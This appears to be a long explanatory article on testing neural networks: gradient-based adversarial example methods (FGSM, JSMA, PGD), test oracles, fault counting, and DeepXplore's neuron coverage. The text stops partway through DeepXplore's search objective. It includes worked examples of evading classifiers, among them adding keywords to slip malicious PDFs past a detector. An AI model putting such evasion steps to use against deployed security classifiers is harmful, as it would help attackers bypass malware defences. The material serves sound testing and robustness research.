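# Gradient-guided test generation for neural networks and the neuron coverage criteria that began with DeepXplore

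## What it means to test a neural network

Gradient-guided test generation finds inputs for which a neural network gives wrong outputs. The tester starts from an input that the network handles correctly, uses the network's derivatives to find the small changes that would most worsen its output, and makes them. Neuron coverage measures a set of tests by how many of the network's internal units they activate. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) combined the two in one testing system, and much of the later work refines or disputes its approach.

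Gradient-guided generation is a way to choose the next test, while neuron coverage is a way to judge the tests a tester already has. One may work well even if the other doesn't. For example, a generator may find plenty of errors even if the coverage score that guides it turns out to mean very little.

### Layers, activations and loss

A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits. The input is a list of numbers, its features; for a small greyscale image these are the brightness values of the pixels. They pass through several layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. One common function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces any negative sum with zero. A neuron with two inputs might compute

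$$a = \max(0,\; 2x_1 - x_2 - 0.3)$$

The result $a$ is the neuron's activation. With $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, it is 0.5. If $x_1$ drops to 0.1, the sum becomes −0.3, so the activation is 0 and the neuron has no influence on the next layer for that input. Pei and colleagues counted 52 neurons in the smallest network they tested (LeNet-1, which reads handwritten digits) and 94,059 in the largest (ResNet50, which classifies photographs). Early layers of an image classifier tend to respond to edges and colours, and later ones to things like noses or wheels, though one cannot always give a single neuron such a label.

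The last layer gives a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability is the network's answer. Training sets the weights automatically, using a loss that measures how wrong the output is for a given input and correct label. For classifiers the usual loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This loss is about 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9, and 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the average loss on labelled examples. The test generators rely on the input gradient, which comes from the same calculus but with the weights held fixed and the input free to vary.

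### Accuracy and rare inputs

Developers usually set aside part of their labelled data before training, then run the trained network on it and report the accuracy, the share of right answers. The LeNet-5 network of Pei and colleagues scored 98.96% on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. That score gives a fair estimate of how often the network errs on images from the same source, but it is a very poor way to detect rare failures. Suppose a condition occurs in one input out of 100,000 and the network always fails on it. A random test set of 10,000 has roughly a one in ten chance of containing such an input. If it contains one, accuracy drops by a hundredth of a percentage point.

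Pei and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary network that tells faces from cars and makes a mistake only when its "nose" and "red" neurons are both strongly active. A picture of a clown would expose the error, but a random sample of faces is unlikely to include one. They also give a real example, in which a Tesla on autopilot hit a white trailer against a bright sky. They say Tesla's test set lacked that combination.

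Averages can also hide errors on inputs that the test set does contain. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a medical imaging model with high overall accuracy that consistently misses a rare, aggressive cancer subtype. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named this effect hidden stratification. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), eight small open language models ranked the correct disease first in about 40% of cases for less rare diseases, but in 5% or fewer for ultra-rare ones. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did better on the ultra-rare cases but still reached only 18.6%, or 22.4% when it reasoned before answering.

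Splitting the results by class would reveal errors of this sort if somebody thought of the class and the test set showed it under realistic conditions. Test sets often don't, because their data come from the same source as the training data and, as Zhang, Harman and colleagues point out in *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), usually don't fully represent future data. A wildlife classifier in *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes* (2026) was already weak on horses and wild turkeys on its ordinary test set. Its accuracy on both fell to about 0% on a second, less biased set with night-time infrared shots and partly hidden animals.

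### Who decides that an output is wrong

Finding a rare input helps only if someone can tell whether the network's output on it is wrong. Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as a function that accepts or rejects the behaviour a tester observes, and that may give no answer for some behaviours. They call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. An unsound oracle therefore misses failures, and an incomplete one raises false alarms.

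A tester can check a program that squares numbers against arithmetic, which serves as the test oracle. Developers train neural networks for tasks whose rules nobody can write down, such as recognizing a pedestrian from pixels, so the tester has no specification to check the output against. A newly generated image also has no label. Testers work around the missing oracle in three ways.

The easiest approach is to assume that the seed's label still holds after the change. For example, if a photograph shows a cat, so does a slightly darker copy. This is a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output should respond to a change of input. Zhang and colleagues explain it with the sine function. Since $\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x)$, a program that returns different values for the two has a bug, and we can tell this without knowing the true sine. For a self-driving car, the relation might be that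 the steering angle should hardly change when the same stretch of road appears in different weather. The assumption becomes less reliable as the change grows. A handwritten 3 can be altered so much that it becomes an 8, and a network that correctly answers "8" then fails the test. Tiny changes avoid this false alarm, but they only test inputs that look much like the seed.

Differential testing needs no labels. The tester gives the same input to several systems that do the same job and takes any disagreement as a sign that at least one of them is wrong. Testers have long used the method on conventional software such as C compilers. It has also found faults in machine learning code. Zhang and colleagues report that Alebiosu and co-workers used it to find 16 faults in seven implementations of naive Bayes and 13 in nineteen implementations of k-nearest neighbour.

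Those implementations were supposed to compute the same thing, which is not quite true of separately trained networks. In the experiments of Pei and colleagues, LeNet-1 and LeNet-5 scored 98.33% and 98.96% on MNIST, so they must disagree on at least 63 of the 10,000 original test images. If an input has only one right answer, a disagreement proves that at least one network erred, but not which one. Testers usually guess by taking a majority vote among three or more networks.

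The worse problem is that differential testing misses any mistake that every network makes. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this limit but consider it minor in practice, because most networks are independently constructed and trained. That seems optimistic, since the three driving networks in their own experiments are variants of one architecture and they trained all three on the same driving data. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) objects to differential testing in general because separate implementations can contain the same errors, and cites Knight and Leveson's 1986 work.

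The remaining option is to ask people, whom Barr and colleagues describe as the final source when no automated oracle is adequate. People are slow and expensive, and some tasks are hard for them too. Pei and colleagues note that even a security professional has trouble telling whether an executable file is malicious without running it. Researchers who study which inputs to label assume that labeling is expensive. *CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) compares selection methods on budgets that cover only 1% to 12% of the test images.

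### When to stop

Suppose a tester with a perfect oracle runs a thousand tests and finds no failures. The network might be good, or the tests might all be alike. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) traces coverage criteria back to this adequacy problem. The criteria are meant to determine when testing can stop.

Conventional software has a workable answer in code coverage. Take a program that computes a parking fee:

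```
fee = 3 * hours
if hours > 24:
    fee = fee - 10
```

A single test with a stay of 30 hours executes every statement, so it achieves 100% statement coverage. Branch coverage also requires a test with a shorter stay, which makes the condition false. Full coverage does not prove the program correct, but low coverage is a definite warning, because a test set cannot reveal a bug in a line that it never runs. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) distinguish between using coverage to grade a finished test set and using it to guide a generator, which keeps altering inputs to reach uncovered parts until it meets a coverage target or runs out of computing time.

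The measure is useless when applied to the code of a neural network. The neuron in the earlier example runs the same line whether its activation is 0.5 or 0. A whole network is a long series of such sums, and an ordinary input passes through all of them. As *CoCoFuzzing* (2021) observes, different inputs often execute the same lines and take the same branches but produce very different behaviour, because the computed values differ.

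Pei and colleagues compared line coverage with neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates, on fifteen networks for tasks from digit recognition to malware detection. Ten randomly picked inputs reached 100% line coverage on every network, and on most of them a single input was enough. The same ten inputs activated at most 34% of the neurons in any network, where a neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a fixed threshold. Pei and colleagues use this difference to argue for neuron coverage.

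*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) identifies a weak point in the analogy with code, though. Testers trust code coverage partly because they assume that inputs which exercise the same code will all pass or all fail, so one can stand for the rest. Adversarial examples, inputs changed too slightly to mislead a person but enough to make the network err, break this assumption for networks. Anyone who proposes a coverage criterion for networks therefore has to show separately that it has some connection with errors.

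### Failures and faults

A failure is a valid input on which the output is wrong, and a fault is the defect that causes it. Suppose a parking discount should begin at exactly 24 hours, but the program uses ">" where it needs ">=". That operator is the fault. Every 24-hour stay is a failure, and there may be thousands in a year, but adding the "=" fixes them all.

A network has no such line, and researchers do not agree on what a fault would be. Humbatova and colleagues, as reported in *TopoMap* (2025), define a fault as an inadequacy caused by a human mistake during development or training. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) points out that no network can guarantee complete accuracy, so a misclassification need not imply a bug. Aghababaeyan and colleagues take a more practical approach, grouping similar failures and counting each group as one fault.

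They first collect every misclassified image from the training and test sets. A separate network, VGG-16, turns each image into 512 numbers describing features such as shapes and colours, and they append the correct class and the class that the tested network gave. They then compress these lists to fewer dimensions and run a clustering algorithm that groups dense clumps and leaves out stray points. The datasets below are handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small colour photographs in ten classes (Cifar-10) and house numbers (SVHN).

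| Dataset | Network | Failures in training set | Failures in test set | Clusters (estimated faults) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 8,055 | 1,215 | 85 |
| MNIST | LeNet-1 | 9,754 | 1,542 | 137 |
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet-4 | 5,636 | 1,157 | 141 |
| Cifar-10 | 12-layer network | 1,173 | 1,707 | 187 |
| Cifar-10 | ResNet20 | 2,191 | 1,384 | 177 |
| SVHN | LeNet-5 | 151 | 3,009 | 147 |

For LeNet-5 on MNIST, that is about 109 failures per estimated fault, including failures outside any cluster. This network was weak, with 87.85% accuracy against the 98.96% that Pei and colleagues got from the same design, so the ratio should not be taken as typical. The fault counts are estimates that depend on settings such as the minimum cluster size and on the assumption that each cluster has a single cause. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested this assumption by adding 85% of a cluster's images to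 the training data, retraining the network, and measuring its accuracy on the other 15%. They reasoned that if the images share a cause, a repair should carry over to the images left out.

With faults estimated this way, one can compare test sets by the number of distinct faults they expose. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues, who call a comparison by failure rates "highly misleading", define a fault detection rate for a test set $T$ of $b$ inputs as

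$$\mathrm{FDR}(T) = \frac{|F_T|}{\min(b, |F|)}$$

where $F_T$ is the set of faults that $T$ reveals and $F$ the set of all known faults. On Cifar-10, where they estimate 319 faults in their network, the 100 images that their method ranked highest achieved a rate of 0.75, or 75 distinct faults for 100 labels. A set of 100 failures that all fell into one cluster would have scored 0.01.

The distinction between failures and faults is especially important for test generators because they can multiply failures so easily. Pei and colleagues warn that tiny changes to one failing image yield many others with the same root cause. A tool that reports 10,000 failing inputs may have found hundreds of faults or only one, and it is impossible to tell which from the count alone.

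## How the loss gradient picks the input features to change, 2013 to 2017

Random changes to an input rarely make a network misclassify it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested such changes on a small network that classifies MNIST digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the training images, and noise three times as strong caused errors on only 5% of them. They then used the network's derivatives to compute a separate change for each image. These changes averaged 0.058 per pixel and made the network misclassify every image. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

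Their method searched for a small change $r$ to an image $x$ that would make the network answer with a chosen wrong class $l$. It minimised

$$c\,\lVert r \rVert + \mathrm{loss}(x + r,\; l)$$

while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The constant $c$ sets how much the size of the change counts against its effect, and they repeated the search with different values of $c$ to find the smallest change that worked. This was slow. Most of the methods that followed are cheaper ways to turn the same derivatives into a change.

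### Backpropagation to the input

During training, backpropagation computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, with the input held fixed. It starts at the loss and works backwards through the layers, multiplying the derivatives of successive steps. The same calculation can continue through the first layer to the input, with the weights held fixed. This gives the input gradient, which contains the derivative of the loss with respect to each input feature.

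Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first published in 2013, write the calculation out for a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons. Each neuron applies the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, which squeezes any sum into the range from 0 to 1. If $g$ is the network's output and $\delta_k$ the activation of hidden neuron $k$, the derivative for feature $i$ is

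$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} = g(1-g)\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\,\delta_k(1-\delta_k)\,v_{ki}$$

Here $v_{ki}$ is the weight that connects feature $i$ to neuron $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight that connects neuron $k$ to the output. The factors $\delta_k(1-\delta_k)$ and $g(1-g)$ are the slopes of the sigmoid at the current values. The sum therefore has one term for each route from the feature to the output. Running the network on $x$ gives every number in the formula, so computing the whole gradient takes only one extra pass through the network.

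Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the input gradient to find which pixels of a photograph matter for its class. They approximated the class score near a given photograph by a linear function whose coefficients are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. A small change to a pixel with a large derivative has a large effect on the score. They drew the sizes of the derivatives as an image, called a saliency map, and used these maps to locate objects, although the network had been trained without object locations. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches the technique, with the warning that the maps tend to be noisy.

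Gradients of different outputs serve different purposes. Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the raw class score rather than the class probability, because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. The gradient of the loss shows which input changes make the answer worse, and the gradient of a single neuron's activation, which DeepXplore later used, shows which changes switch that neuron on.

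These methods require access to the network's weights. A tester who lacks them may be able to use a substitute network instead. Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on only 100 files labeled by the target classifier. Inputs built from the substitutes' gradients fooled the target only slightly less often than inputs built from the target's own gradients.

### A classifier with four features

Take a classifier with two classes and four features, each between 0 and 1. It computes the probability of class 1 as

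$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

with weights $w = (2, -1, 0.5, 0.1)$ and constant $b = -0.5$. The seed input is $x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9)$ and its correct class is 1. The sum inside the sigmoid, called the logit, is

$$2(0.6) - 1(0.2) + 0.5(0.4) + 0.1(0.9) - 0.5 = 0.79$$

This gives $p = 0.688$. The classifier answers "class 1" whenever the logit is above 0, so it gets this input right, with a loss of $-\ln p = 0.374$. The derivative of the loss with respect to feature $i$ works out as $-(1-p)\,w_i$, and the gradient is

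$$-0.312 \times (2, -1, 0.5, 0.1) \approx (-0.62,\; 0.31,\; -0.16,\; -0.03)$$

The signs of the gradient's components show that the loss rises if feature 1, 3 or 4 decreases or feature 2 increases. Their sizes show how much the loss changes per unit of change in each feature, which is twenty times more for feature 1 than for feature 4. To construct a test, the tester also needs a perturbation budget, which limits how far the test may differ from its seed.

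### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, limited the change to each feature separately. No feature may move by more than $\epsilon$, but all of them may move at once. If the loss behaves like a linear function near the seed, every feature adds to it independently, so the most harmful change moves each feature the full distance in its harmful direction. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

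$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

$J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the fixed weights and $y$ the correct class. The sign function keeps only the direction of each derivative.

With $\epsilon = 0.25$, the seed in the example becomes $(0.35, 0.45, 0.15, 0.65)$. The new logit is $0.79 - 0.9 = -0.11$, so the classifier wrongly predicts class 0. Feature 1 accounts for 0.5 of the drop and feature 4 for only 0.025, although both changed by the same amount. Only two of the 16 ways to move each of the four features up or down by 0.25 cause an error, so choosing directions at random would seldom find one.

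Random changes become much less effective than signed steps as the number of features grows, which helps to explain the results of Szegedy and colleagues. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a signed step changes a neuron's sum by $\epsilon m n$ if the neuron has $n$ inputs and its weights have average size $m$. The effects of a random step on the sum mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large, a random step of the same size typically changes the sum by about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, which is 28 times less for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

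For logistic regression, the kind of classifier in the example, the FGSM step is exact, meaning no other change within the same limit increases the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at $\epsilon = 0.25$. The step is only approximate for networks with hidden layers, but one such network still misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits at the same $\epsilon$, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Another misclassified 87.15% of altered CIFAR-10 photographs at $\epsilon = 0.1$.

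### How the budget affects the choice of features

FGSM changes every feature only because it limits each feature's change separately, to at most $\epsilon$. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list three common ways to measure a change: the largest change to any feature ($L_\infty$), the straight-line distance between the two inputs ($L_2$) and the number of features changed ($L_0$). Biggio and colleagues used the sum of the sizes of all the changes ($L_1$). For three of these measures, the table gives the smallest change that brings the example's logit to exactly 0, the point beyond which the model misclassifies it.

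| The budget limits | Change to features 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Largest change | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change ($L_\infty$) | −0.219, +0.219, −0.219, −0.219 | 0.219 | 0.878 |
| Straight-line distance ($L_2$) | −0.300, +0.150, −0.075, −0.015 | 0.300 | 0.541 |
| Total change ($L_1$) | −0.395, 0, 0, 0 | 0.395 | 0.395 |

If the limit is on straight-line distance, each feature moves in proportion to its derivative. If the limit is on total change, it is best to change only feature 1, because the same amount of change has less effect on any other feature. But feature 1 then has to move further than it would under FGSM. Lowering it by 0.25 leaves a logit of 0.29 and a right answer, while lowering it by 0.4 gives a logit of −0.01 and an error.

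If the budget limits only the number of features changed, each feature can move as far as its range allows, so that range matters too. Feature 1 can fall by 0.6, which lowers the logit by 1.2. Feature 2 has half the weight but can rise by 0.8, which lowers the logit by 0.8, just enough to cause an error. Features 3 and 4 cannot cause an error on their own.

Biggio and colleagues saw the same concentration on one feature in a detector of malicious PDF files, whose features were keyword counts. An attacker can easily add keywords but can hardly remove any without breaking the file, so Biggio and colleagues allowed only increases and limited the total number added. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so the search kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight, usually "/Linearized", up to a cap of 100 before turning to the next. Five to ten added keywords were nearly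 always enough to evade the detector. In the four-feature example, allowing only increases would rule out feature 1 and leave feature 2 as the only useful one.

### Ranking features with a saliency map

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, designed a method for changing few features by a large amount. It is known as the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA. They differentiate the network's outputs instead of its loss, which gives a table with one derivative for every pair of a feature and a class (the Jacobian). For a wrong class $t$ that the tester wants the network to answer, each feature then gets a score:

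$$S(x,t)[i] = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \text{ or } \displaystyle\sum_{j \neq t}\dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} > 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\displaystyle\sum_{j \neq t}\dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$F_j$ is the output for class $j$. A feature scores above zero only if increasing it raises the output for class $t$ and lowers the sum of the other outputs. The same formula with the signs reversed scores decreases. In the four-feature example, with class 0 as the target, only feature 2 scores above zero for an increase, at 0.046. For decreases, feature 1 scores 0.184, feature 3 scores 0.012 and feature 4 scores less than 0.001.

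The algorithm changes the best feature by a set amount, recomputes the derivatives at the new input and repeats. It stops when the network outputs the target class, when it has changed the permitted number of features or when no features remain. For MNIST, Papernot and colleagues set each chosen pixel directly to its maximum. Very few single pixels met both conditions, so they scored pairs, in which one pixel can make up for the condition the other fails. In their example, one pixel has derivatives of 5 for the target class and 0.1 for the other classes, and a second has −0.5 and −6. Each pixel fails one condition, but their sums, 4.5 and −5.9, meet both.

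The experiment used 30,000 images of digits and targeted all nine wrong classes for each, making 270,000 attempts in total. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of them, and successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked in only 64.7% of attempts.

JSMA never drops a pixel it has chosen, so it often changes more pixels than necessary. Carlini and Wagner instead began with an image in which every pixel could change and repeatedly froze the pixel that contributed least. For randomly chosen target classes on MNIST, their method changed 16 pixels on average, while two versions of JSMA changed 45 and 56. JSMA also scores pixels in pairs, which takes so much computation that Carlini and Wagner could not run it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each step would have taken about $2^{36}$ operations.

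### Many small steps inside a budget

FGSM computes the gradient only at the seed and then takes its whole step, so it can overshoot. Suppose a network has a single feature and its logit is $5\,|x - 0.4| - 0.2$, which two ReLU neurons can compute. At the seed $x = 0.6$, the logit is 0.8 and the answer is right. The gradient correctly shows that lowering $x$ slightly will lower the logit. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, FGSM jumps to $x = 0.3$, where the logit is 0.3 and the answer is still right. The network gives wrong answers only near $x = 0.4$, which two steps of 0.1 would have reached.

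The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes how Kurakin and colleagues introduced small steps in the Basic Iterative Method. The method repeats the signed step, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping any pixel that strays too far from its original value. Carlini and Wagner compared the iterative method with the single step, using randomly chosen wrong classes as targets. The single step reached the target for 42% of images on MNIST, 51% on Cifar-10 and 2% on ImageNet, while the iterative method did so for 100%, 100% and 99%. According to the survey, though, inputs from the single step are more likely to remain adversarial after being photographed than those from iterative methods, which matters when testing a system through its camera.

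Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the method in its general form, projected gradient descent or PGD. The tester first defines a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes. Each step is then

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ a projection, which returns any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. With a limit of $\epsilon$ per feature, this just means cutting each feature's change back to $\epsilon$. In the four-feature example with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.25$, the logit goes from 0.79 to 0.43 and then 0.07. The third step would carry each feature 0.3 from the seed, so the projection cuts this to 0.25 and the logit ends at −0.11. That is the FGSM result again, because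 the logit in this example is linear.

Mądry and colleagues also started each search at a random point within the budget, and sometimes repeated it from several such points. They tested networks they had trained on PGD examples to make them harder to fool. The table shows the networks' accuracy under attack. Pixel values range from 0 to 1 for MNIST and from 0 to 255 for Cifar-10.

| Search | MNIST, $\epsilon = 0.3$ | Cifar-10, $\epsilon = 8$ |
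|---|---|---|
| None (original images) | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, short | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, long | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

On MNIST, FGSM exposed errors on 4.4% of the images, and the longest PGD search exposed errors on 10.7%. A tester who used only FGSM would have missed more than half of the images that this network could be made to misclassify.

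Longer searches eventually stop finding much higher losses. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses for each image were close together, without outliers. They conjecture that no other method that uses only gradients of the loss will do much better. They acknowledge that isolated points with far higher loss may exist, but say these must be hard to find with gradients.

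### Where the gradient misleads

The gradient describes the network only at one point. For one loss function, Carlini and Wagner found that the gradient's average size grew from about $2^{-20}$ near the original image to $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example, a roughly 500,000-fold increase. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that training against single-step attacks can make the problem worse by producing a loss that curves sharply around the data points. A single step along the gradient then fails to fool the network, even though a change in another direction still would. Small steps and random starts help because they sample the gradient in more places.

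Gradient-guided methods help less when the gradient vanishes. A sigmoid neuron saturates when its sum is very large or very negative, so its activation hardly responds to further change. The factor $\delta(1-\delta)$ in the formula of Biggio and colleagues is at most 0.25, and it falls to 0.000045 when the sum is 10. A ReLU neuron with a negative sum has a derivative of exactly zero. For example, the two-input neuron described earlier, $\max(0,\; 2x_1 - x_2 - 0.3)$, is off at $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, and its zero gradient does not show that raising $x_1$ to 0.3 would switch it on.

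A vanishing gradient can make a weak network look robust. In the PDF experiments, Biggio and colleagues found that the search stalled on flat regions after a few steps, which made neural networks seem much harder to fool than the other classifiers. After they added a term to the objective that pulled the search towards known harmless files, it succeeded much more often.

Defensive distillation, a training method meant to harden networks, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner showed that it did so largely by inflating the logits. The average total size of a network's logits rose from 5.8 to 482, which pushed the output probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that many gradients rounded to zero. They switched to an objective based on differences between logits, which do not saturate, and found adversarial examples for every image they tried. So when a gradient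 search finds no failures, the tester should first check that the gradient wasn't zero.

Derivatives are also hard to compare when features are on different scales, because a derivative measures the effect of one unit of change and the unit may be arbitrary. Suppose feature 4 in the example is a length of 0.9 metres with weight 0.1. If the developer stores it in kilometres, the value becomes 0.0009 and an equivalent classifier has a weight of 100. This classifier gives the same answers, but feature 4 now has by far the largest derivative, and an FGSM step of 0.25 moves it by 250 metres. Testers therefore need to put features on a common scale or give each its own limit. This is easy for images because all pixels share the same range.

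Some features can change only in whole steps. A PDF file can contain a keyword three or four times, but not three and a half, and a word in a sentence can only be replaced by another word. Networks that read text usually represent each word as a list of numbers, so a gradient exists, but a small step along it generally ends at a point that corresponds to no word. Biggio and colleagues suggest choosing, among the permitted neighbours of the current input, one whose change best matches the gradient and also improves the objective. They need to check the objective because a whole step may be too large for the linear approximation to hold. Pixels also take whole values, from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner note that rounding rarely matters for an FGSM step of 0.1 but can undo the much smaller changes that their own attacks make, so they round first and then adjust single pixels to repair the result.

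### Shortcomings as testing tools

These methods came mostly from security research, where a single misclassified input can be a success. A tester wants distinct faults, but the methods don't record what earlier tests found, so the roughly 262,000 misclassified digits of Papernot and colleagues could largely repeat one another. Random starts provide some variety. The end points that Mądry and colleagues reached from one image were about as far apart as random points within the allowed perturbation. But the losses at those end points were nearly equal, so the loss doesn't help a tester choose a new kind of failure over a repeat of an old one.

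The methods also lack a rule for when to stop testing. PGD stops after a set number of steps, and JSMA stops when it reaches its target or uses up its budget, but these rules only end the search from one seed. A tester cannot use them to decide whether a thousand seeds are enough.

The methods' only test oracle is the assumption that a changed input keeps the seed's label, so the changes they allow have to be small. Mądry and colleagues note that a limit above 0.5 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, would allow any image to be turned into a uniform grey. Later studies examined how often altered inputs stay valid. Differential testing only partly solves this problem, because it misses any wrong answer that the networks share. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST, computed image changes for one of them, and enlarged those changes to a size of 0.1. The other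 network misclassified 43% of the resulting images, compared with 2.7% when the images had random noise of the same size.

Pei and colleagues also objected that adversarial images exercised only 52.3% of the network's logic by their neuron coverage measure. DeepXplore kept the gradient search but added the activation of unused neurons to the quantity it maximises.

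## DeepXplore and the first neuron coverage measure, 2017

Pei and colleagues presented DeepXplore at the Symposium on Operating Systems Principles in October 2017. The tester supplies several trained networks that do the same job, along with some unlabelled seed inputs. DeepXplore changes each seed until one network disagrees with the others, while also trying to activate neurons that no earlier test has activated. It stops when neuron coverage reaches a target the tester chose.

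### Counting activated neurons

Neuron coverage (NC) is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold $t$ on at least one test:

$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \exists\, x \in T,\; \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t\}|}{|N|}$$

$T$ is the test set, $N$ the set of neurons and $\mathrm{out}(n,x)$ the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$. In the paper's example, a network with eight neurons receives a picture of a red car, and five of the neurons have activations above the threshold of 0, so coverage is 5/8, or 62.5%. If a picture of a face then activated the other three, the two tests together would reach 100%.

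The formula in the paper has ∀ ("for all") where ∃ ("there is at least one") should be. Taken literally, it counts only the neurons that are active on every test, so adding tests could never raise coverage. In the example, adding the picture of the face would lower coverage from 0.625 to 0. This is clearly a slip, because elsewhere Pei and colleagues count a neuron if its output exceeds the threshold "for at least one input".

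DeepXplore justifies neuron coverage with research suggesting that each neuron tends to detect its own feature of the input independently of the others. If so, a test set that activates more neurons exercises more of the rules the network has learned. But in the paper's own clown example, the error occurs only when the "nose" and "red" neurons are active together, so a test set with an ordinary face and a red car would cover both neurons without triggering the error.

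Foretellix's blog post *DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems* (2017) suggests also covering combinations, such as a car and a dog on the road together. DeepXplore's authors replied, in an exchange included in the post, that they were thinking about extending the definition, for example to paths through several neurons. Later criteria used both ideas.

### Thresholds and scaling

Different layers can produce outputs in very different ranges, which makes a single threshold hard to apply. Pei and colleagues therefore rescaled the outputs of such networks to lie between 0 and 1, separately for each layer and each input:

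$$\mathrm{scaled}(n,x) = \frac{\mathrm{out}(n,x) - \min}{\max - \min}$$

The minimum and maximum are taken over the outputs of the layer's neurons on that input. Suppose a layer's four neurons output 0, 0.5, 2 and 4. The scaled values are 0, 0.125, 0.5 and 1, so at a threshold of 0.75 only the last neuron counts as activated. If another input produces 0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, the second neuron's scaled value rises to 0.83, and it counts as activated even though its output is still 0.5.

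*DeepGauge* (2018), which introduced finer criteria, objects to this inconsistency and to using one threshold for all neurons, because some neurons' outputs are always small and hardly vary, so even a slightly higher threshold makes them impossible to activate. Scaling also gives the most active neuron in a layer a value of 1, so it counts as activated at any threshold below 1, however weakly it responds.

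A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of outputs instead of one number, so neuron coverage also needs a rule for handling these grids. *DeepTest* (2017), a tool for testing driving networks that shares authors with DeepXplore, treats each filter as one neuron, averages its grid, and compares the average with a threshold of 0.2. A filter that responds strongly to something in one corner of the image may therefore count as inactive.

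The score depends heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, Pei and colleagues covered 17 of LeNet-1's 52 neurons (32.7%) with ten random images and 30 (57.7%) with all 10,000 MNIST test images. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, ran the DeepXplore code at a threshold of 0 and covered all of LeNet-1's neurons with two generated inputs.

Sekhon and Fleming also report an average neuron coverage of 30.5% for ten random inputs on the three LeNets, and again give the threshold as 0. Pei and colleagues' three figures at a threshold of 0.75 have exactly the same average, so the stated threshold is probably a mistake.

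### The search step by step

DeepXplore generates tests as follows:

1. Take a seed $x$ that all the networks assign to the same class $c$.
2. Pick one network $j$ at random. The search will try to change this network's answer.
3. Pick at random a neuron $n$ that no test has activated so far.
4. Compute the gradient of the objective below with respect to the input, edit it to satisfy the constraints, multiply it by the step size $s$ and add the result to $x$.
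5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until network $j$ disagrees with the others. Then save the input as a test and record which neurons it activated.

The program goes through the seeds in a cycle until it reaches the target coverage. The objective that it tries to increase is

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

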